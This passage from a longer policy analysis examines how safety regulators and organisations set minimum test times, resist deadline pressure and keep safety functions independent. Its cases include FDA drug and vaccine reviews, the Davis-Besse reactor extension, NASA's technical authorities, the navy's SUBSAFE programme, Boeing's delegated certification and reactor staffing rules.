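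The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same two minimums but exempts gliders, some balloons and airships, and aeroplanes of up to 2,722 kg (6,000 pounds). In the United States, the FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-powered Airplanes* (2010) proposed extending the requirement to turbine-powered aeroplanes below that weight. Low weight is a poor guide to how complicated an aeroplane is once manufacturers put jet engines in small ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* also requires at least 100 hours of proving flights, on top of certification tests, for an aeroplane type that is new to a kind of airline operation.

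Drug trials treat the number of patients and the length of treatment separately. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for drugs intended for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it in *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). The table adds the bound from the rule of three to the guideline's numbers.

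| Patients | Length of treatment | Highest rate of harm still plausible if no patient suffers it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 0.5% to 1% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

The guideline gives the 3% figure for the one-year group. Its drafters thought that most harmful effects first appear within a few months, so they asked for only a small group to continue for a year. They described the choice of 100 patients as largely a judgement about detection and practicality. They did not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. A harm at that rate will still affect 1,000 people if a million later take the drug, so regulators also depend on reports made after approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to monitor new drugs on the market.

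The guideline lists reasons for departing from these numbers. A company needs more patients or longer treatment if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a harm that develops late, or if the drug's benefit is small. Fewer patients may be enough if the disease is rare. The company and the regulator can settle most of these points before the trial starts, so neither has to decide them a few weeks before the launch date.

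### Two months of follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines

By autumn 2020, several companies were testing COVID-19 vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, and President Trump had raised hopes of a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA's draft guidance on emergency authorisation asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so up to half the volunteers could have had less. Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, two of the agency's vaccine officials, explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that harmful effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks. Two months would also give some indication of whether protection lasted beyond the body's first immune response.

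The FDA sent the guidance to the White House for clearance in September. Officials there, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, objected to the follow-up period and held the document for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the same criteria in briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers, who were due to meet later that month. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump complained on Twitter of a "political hit job".

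The two-month criterion had little formal protection, because FDA guidance does not bind companies and the president could have dismissed the agency's commissioner, Stephen Hahn. But companies still had reasons to follow it. FDA officials had already told them what they wanted, and nine vaccine developers had publicly promised in September not to apply before they had adequate evidence. A company that applied early would also have had to defend itself at a public meeting, before scientists who knew the criterion.

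Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and applied for authorization eleven days later, on 20 November, when it had the safety data. COVID-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day at the time, so even a short delay did harm, although the first doses were too scarce to have prevented more than a small share of those deaths.

The assurance that the FDA got in return was useful but limited. In a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people, a two-month median means that about 10,000 of them have been observed for at least two months. If none of the 10,000 suffers a particular harm, its rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Inflammation of the heart, a rare side effect that mainly affects young men, was discovered in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines. It usually begins within days, so finding it in a trial would have required more participants, and a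 longer trial of the same size would not have helped much.

### The Davis-Besse extension

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found it much harder to defend a deadline it set in 2001. Inspectors at one plant had found cracks in some of the tubes that pass through the steel lid of a pressurised-water reactor. On 3 August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their lids by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The deadline limited how long a plant could run without an inspection rather than setting a minimum test time, but it met the same kind of pressure because a thorough inspection requires a shutdown. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant would close for refuelling anyway.

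The NRC's staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, and on 21 November the director of the agency's reactor office sent it to the commissioners for information. Eight days later, the director accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002 if FirstEnergy took some extra precautions.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, states that after the shutdown workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the six-inch lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through all the carbon steel at that spot, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's cooling water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

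The NRC's inspector general, an auditor inside the agency, investigated the extension and reported in December 2002. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) quotes all five findings. The inspector general found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision, contrary to the purpose of the NRC's own request. The staff had picked 31 December without scientific analysis, to give plants five months to prepare, and could not explain why it was safer than 1 January. They also appeared to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. The reactor office's director told investigators that he had never intended to issue the order, though the other officials concerned had agreed to it. The office had accepted FirstEnergy's precautions without fully understanding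 them or recording its reasons.

Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied for a unanimous Commission that only the last of these findings was even partly correct. The request had always let a plant justify a later date. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that the cracks posed no significant safety concern before 16 February, and the cracks later found were within the range the staff had predicted. The staff did not know about the corrosion when they made the decision. Meserve also denied that the director had raised any doubts about the order with senior colleagues.

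Meserve's defence is fairly strong on the cracks. But inspectors also open up a reactor to find problems that nobody has predicted, and the NRC staff's calculation of the risk from cracks did not include the value of doing so. Still, the extension added only 47 days to several years of corrosion, so keeping to 31 December would have revealed the cavity sooner but not prevented it.

GAO mainly criticised the procedure. The NRC had no guidance on when to close a plant, so its staff borrowed guidance for changes to operating licences. They did not always follow it, and they took more than a year to put their rationale in writing. GAO also found that the estimated risk exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC (2004) replied that GAO had overstated the estimate tenfold, and that the added risk of core damage was 5 in a million per reactor-year, not 5 in 100,000. NIRS, a group that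 campaigns against nuclear power, reproduces a staff assessment from the day after the compromise. In it, staff put the added risk between 1.1 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000, a more than hundredfold range that could support almost any shutdown date. They also noted that safety margins had probably shrunk.

FirstEnergy pressed for the delay to save money. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company expected to pay $10 million to $15 million a month for replacement power while the reactor was offline, so a separate month-long shutdown for the inspection would have cost roughly that much. The plant ended up staying closed until March 2004, which at the same monthly rate comes to at least $250 million.

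The FDA's two months was also a round number, but its officials could explain why two months was better than one, and they had published the reason before any company applied. The FDA also had the advantage that a company could not sell its vaccine until the agency agreed, so any delay kept the vaccine off the market while testing continued. Davis-Besse was already running and would keep running during a delay. FirstEnergy formally had to justify the later inspection date, but in practice the NRC's staff had to justify the earlier one.

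### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines limit how long a task may take, so they reduce any margin that the people doing it would have liked to keep. FDA drug reviews are a good place to measure the effect. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications, and in return the agency aims to finish 90% of reviews on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs, and for others it was 12 months at first and later 10. Patients gained from faster reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average review time of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

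Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared later safety problems in drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those in drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had more withdrawals from the market and more new black-box warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, reanalysed the data, pointed out errors and challenged the result. Carpenter accepted some corrections but replied that the FDA's records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others.

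Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. On those counts, the odds of a serious problem are about 3.4 times as high near a deadline, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 8. There is a dispute about errors in the records, and if only three of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the interval would include 1, the value for no difference.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They first looked at the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the deadlines came in, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak in the sixth month before the deadlines, so the FDA was clearly approving drugs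 to meet the deadline.

Carpenter and colleagues used 337 drugs from 1993 onwards to study safety. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and those of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. These drugs must overlap heavily with the 314 in the corrected study, so one result is only a partial check on the other. Based on data about the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs late in the review, when staff settle the label's warnings and the plans for managing known risks. That would fit the ten-week example, in which testing suffered because it came last.

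Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so they could pile up near the deadline and cause more harm later even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by allowing for a drug's novelty and priority status. Dates unrelated to any particular drug provide better evidence. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers approvals in the United States, Europe and parts of Asia. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, more than double an even monthly share, although Cohen, Gurun and Li knew of no formal year-end target at any of these regulators. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose before the Lunar New Year, with no matching rise elsewhere.

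Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects, in both the United States and the European Union. Reports are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs get more of them, but the American result held when Cohen and colleagues allowed for the size of the market. They found no sign that companies timed risky applications for December or that the December drugs were more novel, so hurried reviews seem a likely cause. It is less clear whether the hurry does harm overall, because faster approval also helps patients who need the drug, and the data do not show how many benefit.

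Cohen and colleagues suggested two remedies. A regulator could cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or it could hold December's approvals for a second look in early January. The second remedy is a short waiting period, which helps by moving some of the work past the date that caused the rush. Later sections discuss waiting periods for AI models.

### How time floors fail

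The simplest way to get around a minimum test time is to fill the hours with easy work. A manufacturer with doubts about an aircraft's cooling system could fly 300 hours in mild weather and learn nothing about it, which is why the European guidance calls for a range of conditions. Crossrail lost weeks of signalling tests in a similar way. A minimum should therefore specify the tests as well as the time. The engine rule specifies the test sequence and the number of repeats, so an engine that idled for 150 hours would not qualify.

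A minimum test time is harder to apply when the product changes during testing. Suppose a software team must test for ten weeks and rewrites part of its program in week eight. If the test period never restarts, the team can release a program that differs from the one it tested. But restarting the period after every change gives the team a strong reason to leave small faults alone or save the fixes for after the launch. A sensible compromise is to repeat every test whose results the change could affect, and to let someone outside the project decide which tests those are. The European phrase "not significantly different" allows for this judgement but does not specify who should make it.

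Case-by-case extensions also weaken floors. Each request is for a few more days, which nearly always add little risk, so a regulator that has to prove each date is safer than the next cannot hold to any date. The NRC's staff would have been in a better position if they could have replied that the date stood unless FirstEnergy showed, in writing and by a set day, that one of a short list of exceptions applied. A regulator should also keep a running count of extensions, as with any waiver (the next section discusses NASA's), since ten one-week delays add up to more than two months.

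People tend to do just enough to meet a requirement, so even a minimum test time that everyone respects can become a target. Pfizer applied for authorization almost as soon as it had two months of follow-up, which was reasonable in a pandemic. Similarly, FDA reviewers finish an unusual number of reviews just before their deadline. A drug company may be tempted to consider a year of testing on 100 patients sufficient, even when earlier results hint at a late harm. If the drug seriously injures 1% of patients within a year, the chance that none of the 100 is injured is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A million patients taking it for a year would suffer 10,000 serious injuries.

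Raising the minimum for every drug would be an expensive way to prevent this, since many drugs give no cause for concern. It would be cheaper to make the company state, before testing starts, the highest rate of serious harm it is prepared to miss, and then calculate the number of patients from that rate. A company that sets the rate at 0.5% needs about 600 patients for the full year. One that still wants to stop at 100 patients would have to write in its application that the drug might seriously injure up to 3% of the people who take it.

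## Giving the safety function its own authority and budget

A ten-week test floor is only as strong as the person who has to refuse an exception in week 36. If that person works for the project manager, the floor will probably give way. Many organisations therefore leave the decision to an independent safety function, but "independent" can mean four different things:

- *Reporting line.* People outside the project hire the safety staff, appraise them and set their pay.
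- *Budget.* The safety unit's money does not come from the project it checks.
- *Technical competence.* The unit has enough knowledge and data to do its own analysis.
- *Power to stop work.* When the unit refuses its approval, work stops unless a named superior overrules it.

An organisation can provide only one or two of these and still sincerely call its safety unit independent. NASA has lacked each of them at some point.

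### What happens when one is missing

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the left wing during launch. In its chapter on how NASA was organised, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston who simultaneously represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. The chief ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch while also advising the shuttle's manager on safety, so the review partly assessed the chief's own work.

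The budget had a similar flaw. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from NASA's field centres, so a programme with less money got less checking, and the safety experts' jobs depended on the programmes they checked. The GAO had criticised this arrangement in 1990 and called for central funding, but NASA had still not introduced it in 2003.

NASA was short of technical competence on Starliner, the Boeing capsule that took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. NASA eventually brought it back empty, and the astronauts came home on another company's spacecraft after more than nine months instead of eight days. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises the investigation that NASA released in February 2026, which listed a "hands-off approach" early in the programme as one of three root causes. That approach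 had kept NASA from learning enough about the spacecraft. NASA could have refused to launch, but it did not know enough to judge the thrusters well. It also had a motive not to examine them closely, because it wanted two companies flying crews. According to Aerospace America, that wish at times overrode technical concerns.

Two reviews of space shuttle repairs show the effect of a power to stop work. After the Challenger accident of 1986, a team from the National Academy of Sciences could reject NASA's technical changes, and it rejected the first two redesigns of the failed rocket joint. After the Columbia accident, NASA appointed a task group that apparently could only advise. The briefing paper in the House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2003) adds that the Academy had offered to do the job again and that NASA had apparently declined.

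Even a formal power to stop work can go unused, as when the NRC drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse and then accepted a compromise.

### The Columbia board's remedy

The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought no manager could be a reliable check on all of these at once, and NASA's use of waivers suggests why. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. It granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, so many were probably unavoidable. But nobody can keep track of 3,233 exceptions, and some had serious consequences. The design requirements prohibited any foam from hitting the shuttle's heat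 protection, and NASA used waivers to keep flying when foam did.

The board recommended a technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run its own risk analyses and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

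The board's system stops project managers from saving time by signing their own waivers. Under the old system, a manager with a part that failed its test could change the part, delay the launch or sign a waiver, and only the waiver added no expense or delay. The manager would instead have to persuade someone who gains nothing from an earlier launch to approve the waiver.

The board based its proposal partly on three organisations with good records: the navy's submarine safety programme, its nuclear reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It reported that 2.9% of the launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed, against 14.6% of commercial ones. However, the figures come from a briefing under the corporation's own name at a launch safety forum, and the two groups may have used different rockets. The board also chose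 its three examples because they had succeeded, so they can't show how often a similar structure fails.

The organisational changes were also easier to postpone than the repairs. According to the board's executive summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), NASA had to fix the main physical problems before the next launch, while most of the organisational changes were conditions for continuing to fly. NASA needed only a detailed plan for the reorganisation before that launch.

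NASA promised to review all the waivers, which went further than the board had asked. But it gave the job to the shuttle programme, which had written them, and set a target of January 2004. That left less than five months, so the reviewers would have had to get through more than thirty waivers every working day.

### What NASA built

NASA first responded in July 2003 by announcing a new Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley site in Virginia, which it described as in line with the board's thinking. NASA withdrew that description after the board publicly disagreed. The centre gave NASA a pool of engineers who could study a problem independently of the project. This helped with technical competence, but the centre did not control waivers. NASA still lists the centre's director among the agency's leaders in 2026.

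NASA first gave authority over waivers to a central system under its chief engineer, then moved most of it to its field centres in 2006. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three technical authorities under the later arrangement, for engineering, safety and health. The head of the agency delegates each one through a senior official at headquarters to named people at the centres. A project's chief engineer, for example, sits on the project's boards and works with its staff every day, but the project does not pay the chief engineer's salary, and managers in the centre's engineering department sign the annual appraisal.

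Suppose NASA requires a tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project team worried about a new material sets itself a target of 2. The team can later return to 1.5 without approval, because it chose the higher target itself, but it needs a waiver from the technical authority to go down to 1.4. If the authority refuses, the team can accept the decision, appeal to the next level or withdraw its request. This arrangement protects the required 1.5 but not the extra margin, which a team under pressure is likely to give up first.

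The power to stop work is narrower than the board's plan implied. A decision on a waiver is binding, but when a technical authority dissents from any other decision, the programme's manager may go ahead "at risk" during the appeal, after telling the next level up. This keeps small disagreements from stopping everything, but if the appeal takes three weeks and the test flight is in two, the flight can take place before the appeal is decided.

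NASA has also spread out the work of approving exceptions. NASA (2021) lets officials further down the safety chain approve changes to most mission safety requirements, except in six areas, which include spacecraft that carry people, nuclear flight safety and accident investigation. This division seems reasonable, since a headquarters office that had to sign every minor exception would soon stop reading them.

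The Starliner mission tested this system under pressure, with mixed results. Investigators interviewed 66 people, some of whom felt that NASA's sceptics had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the same reversal in 2003. Managers had refused engineers the pictures of Columbia's wing that they needed to prove there was a problem. Starliner was also under persistent schedule pressure, and in the five or so years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date.

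Still, the sceptics prevailed, and NASA chose not to put the astronauts on the returning capsule. On the way down another thruster failed, leaving only one that could do its job, and the investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed a crew. It is hard to tell how much credit the technical authorities deserve for NASA's decision.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, criticized how NASA handled the mission. In its annual report for 2025, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel blamed a "diffusion of safety accountability" for NASA's failure to declare an official mishap during the flight. It also warned that contracts for buying transport as a service had weakened NASA's technical oversight. NASA's announcement of the report lists technical authority,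 staffing and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges.

### The dispute over changing it

In June 2025 NASA's leaders told staff that they wanted to make the technical authorities more efficient. Vanessa Wyche, then the acting associate administrator, asked, "How much should we be spending on oversight?", according to Wattles's CNN report, *In scathing letter, NASA workers rebuke ‘rapid and wasteful changes’ at agency*. A month later 287 current and former staff and other scientists signed a protest, *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, about half of them anonymously. The text, hosted by Stand Up for Science, now has 363 signatures. The signatories objected to any change to the technical authorities made for reasons other than safety, including preparing for budget cuts. NASA replied that it would never compromise on safety and would protect safety-critical jobs.

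One signatory, the former astronaut Garrett Reisman, partly agreed with the leadership. He thought that NASA might have become too cautious after Columbia and that some changes to the technical authorities could be welcome. But he had little confidence that the administration would make them carefully.

In May 2026, NASA (2026) announced a reorganisation in which its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also become chief engineer, and the directorates running its missions would report to the head of the agency, Jared Isaacman, instead of Kshatriya. Isaacman (*A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, 2026) argued that this fits the Columbia board's conclusions because Kshatriya no longer has missions to deliver and can be more objective. Scott Pace, a former NASA official, told SpacePolicyOnline (*NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026) that the plan looked reasonable and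 reflected past lessons.

Isaacman's argument is sound on the reporting line. He also promised the field centres enough money to maintain their critical skills whatever their missions, which is close to what the GAO wanted in 1990. The weak point is that the chief engineer now has a second large job, which includes supervising all the centre directors. If an engineer appeals against a centre director's decision, that director's boss may therefore hear the appeal. Isaacman also wants the technical authorities to work with "rigorous impatience", which is odd because their job sometimes requires them to delay work.

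He gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend ways to "align, integrate, and empower" the authorities while preserving their independence. Whatever Kshatriya recommends, the authorities will have fewer experienced people to draw on. The safety panel expects NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest size since 1960.

### Submarines that may not dive without a certificate

The navy's programme, called SUBSAFE, began two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing 129 people. According to Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan's testimony to the House Committee on Science in October 2003, Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard could check joints with ultrasound only if this did not delay the ship, so it tested only 145. Of those, 14% were substandard, which suggests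 that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and those that let it surface after a flood. Certification works roughly like this:

1. Engineers mark the boundary of the certified systems on the design.
2. The shipyard collects what the navy calls objective quality evidence for the work inside that boundary, such as records of materials, welds and pressure tests that somebody else can verify.
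3. Auditors check this evidence before the submarine goes to sea for trials, which include a dive to its full test depth.
4. The navy then certifies the submarine for unrestricted use.
5. When anyone later opens a certified system, the crew or shipyard must record the work, test it and restore the certification. Until then the submarine may have to stay at shallower depths.

The last step gives the navy an option between approval and a complete ban. A submarine limited to half its usual depth can still be used to train a crew, so the safety staff can insist on a restriction without stopping all operations.

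Three separate authorities share the decisions. A programme manager controls money and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and decides which solutions are acceptable, and a safety and quality office checks compliance. The manager can choose among the acceptable solutions but cannot add a cheaper one. The manager needs approval from both other authorities to depart from a requirement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the navy granted few waivers and that the programme was "relatively immune to budget pressures".

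The auditors examine each submarine's records before certification. Every year or two, they also examine the working practices of each shipyard and other organisation involved. In 1985, more than twenty years after the programme began, the navy set up an independent safety and quality office following a review that raised concerns that discipline might have slipped.

According to Sullivan, the navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes from 1915 to 1963, one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 21 by now.

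The old rate exaggerates the improvement, because it includes small, primitive boats from the First World War. Between 1945 and 1963 the navy lost three submarines, or one every six years, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more since. Such a large gap is very unlikely to be luck. But hulls, pipework, navigation and crew training also improved a great deal in the same period, and there was no second fleet without SUBSAFE for comparison. The count also leaves out USS Miami, which the navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012. SUBSAFE probably deserves a good part of the credit for reducing losses through flooding, which it was designed to prevent.

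### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees make many of the findings on its behalf. At Boeing these employees form a special unit. They know the aircraft very well and have the formal power to stop work by refusing approval. But Boeing pays them, and for years Boeing managers had a large say in their careers.

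The arrangement drew attention after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know this. The final report on the aircraft by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the employees acting for the FAA who responded, 39% perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

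Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of such a unit and assign its own advisers to them. The law bans managers from interfering with the members' work and limits what the FAA may delegate for new safety-critical designs. It also ordered a review by outside experts.

In February 2024, the experts reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still punish a member of the unit through pay and through furlough ranking, the order in which people lose work when the company cuts back. An engineer who depends on the salary will think of these risks before signing a refusal.

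In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The law against interference had been in force for almost three years. The member had apparently reached the right conclusion, so training more experts would not have solved this problem.

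The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019 and 2022 respectively. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This is a clever compromise, because the FAA can compare what the two sets of inspectors find and will know something is wrong if Boeing's consistently find fewer defects.

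### Risk managers at banks

Accident cases are limited as evidence because investigators look hardest at organisations that have just failed. Banks offer a broader comparison. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied several dozen of the largest American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. It includes whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

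They measured tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, as a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Those with a high index before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

It is harder to show that the risk function caused this. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the bank would have done well even with a weak risk officer. Using the previous year's index and comparing each bank with itself over time reduces this problem, but a board could still have become more cautious and changed both at once. The index also combines authority, pay and expertise, so a designer cannot tell from it which to strengthen first.

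In a study of banks in the same crisis, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. This suggests that reporting lines may matter, although the same doubt about cautious boards applies.

### Lost knowledge and divided responsibility

Many managers dislike separate safety units for reasons other than saving money. Someone who leaves a project soon loses track of how it works, and a project manager who knows that another office will check for danger may feel free to concentrate on the deadline. Sean O'Keefe, who ran NASA at the time of the Columbia accident, did not want outsiders to approve the shuttle's return to flight because he feared it would make it less clear that NASA's managers were responsible.

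NASA's history supports the worry about knowledge. After Challenger, the agency created a safety office at headquarters that mostly wrote policy. By 2003, system safety engineering had become separate from mainstream engineering and was too weak to influence designs. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's damaged wing but said very little. Moving them to another building and giving them more senior titles would have made these problems worse.

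A safety engineer can work inside a project without depending on it for pay or promotion. NASA's project chief engineers do this, and the arrangement has few drawbacks beyond complicated reporting lines. The navy's reactor programme makes the engineers in charge of the technical requirements responsible for safety, and regularly sends key headquarters staff to work in the field. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to learn the technology and to outlast a few superiors who want faster results. Boeing's unit also had the technical knowledge, and would have been much stronger if the FAA had controlled its members' pay. Designers of schemes that put outside evaluators inside AI companies, which a later section covers, must also decide whether those evaluators will depend on the company for pay or promotion.

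The worry about responsibility is harder to dismiss, since people do relax when they know someone else is checking. The best remedy is to require the project manager to show that the system is safe, with evidence that the safety unit can accept or send back. In 2002 a task force on the shuttle proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two. A manager holding a key would still have to approve the launch and answer for that decision. The arrangement fails when the safety unit has to prove danger, because the manager can then launch whenever the unit runs out of time.

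### Signs that the independence is real

An outsider can learn a lot from the list of open waivers (those still in force). The total matters less than whether it is rising or falling, how old the waivers are and who signed them. A very short list may mean that the project meets its requirements, or that someone has quietly relaxed them, so it helps to read the old requirements as well. Open waivers are also a late warning sign. In a computer model of NASA's technical authority that Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT built (2005), open waivers increased quickly only after risk was already high, while the number of problems under investigation responded sooner.

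| What to check | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Open waivers | A steady or falling number, each with an expiry date | A number that jumps before every deadline |
| Age of waivers | Someone has re-examined each one in the past year or two | A third have had no review for ten years |
| Who signs them | A named engineer whom the project does not pay | The project manager, or a committee that the manager chairs |
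| Refusals | A few each year, after which the work waited | None that anyone can remember |
| Pay and redundancy | Managers outside the project decide | The project's managers rank the safety staff |
| Budget | It stayed the same when the project's budget fell | The unit bills the project for its hours |
| Analysis | The unit has raw data and sometimes contradicts the project | The unit works from the project's slides |
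| Dissent | The work pauses until a superior answers in writing | The project carries on and the answer comes after the launch |
| Previous heads of the unit | They served full terms | They left soon after refusing an approval |

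## Setting minimum staffing levels

Some safety work has to happen within minutes of something going wrong, so it cannot wait for a reviewer's approval. To set a minimum staffing level for that work, a regulator has to turn a need such as "handle an emergency at night" into a number of people.

One way to set a minimum staffing level is to work out how many people the necessary tasks require. Suppose that in the worst emergency a plant prepares for, one person must stay at the controls, another must walk to a valve and close it within ten minutes, and a third must direct them and call for help. If nobody can do two of these jobs at once, the minimum is three people, or two if the valve closes automatically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this method to judge new reactor designs. The alternative is to compare many sites and look for the staffing level below which results get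 worse, as the American nursing-home regulator did.

### A fixed table for reactor operators

The NRC published its minimum numbers of reactor operators on 11 July 1983. NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a document that includes guidance for staff who review newer designs, traces them to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), is part of the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the online text of the main reactor regulations. It sets the numbers in a table, and these are its minimums for some common arrangements:

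| Reactors operating | Control rooms | Senior operators per shift | Operators per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on a single-reactor site | One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | One, shared | 2 | 3 |
| Two | Two | 3 | 4 |

Everyone counted toward the minimum must hold an NRC licence. An inspector can check compliance by counting people and looking at their licences, and the owner's finances don't affect the result. Temporary shortfalls are acceptable only under criteria in the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence.

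The table sets minimums only for licensed operators, so a plant can comply with it while cutting the technicians who maintain its instruments. It also covers only plants with up to three reactors, so it has no row for a plant that runs a dozen small ones from one control room.

The owner of a new design can ask for an exemption. NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* refers applicants to NUREG-1791, the agency's guide to assessing such requests. A newer set of rules, Part 53, replaces the table with a staffing plan for each plant. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes by how much they rely on people to limit an accident. For plants that rely more on people, it requires applicants to explain why their proposed number of operators is enough in every mode of operation and to support this with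 human factors analysis, the study of what people can reliably do with the equipment and time they have. The NRC's guidance also lets reviewers accept other available engineering expertise in place of a dedicated shift technical adviser, an engineer who supports the operators.

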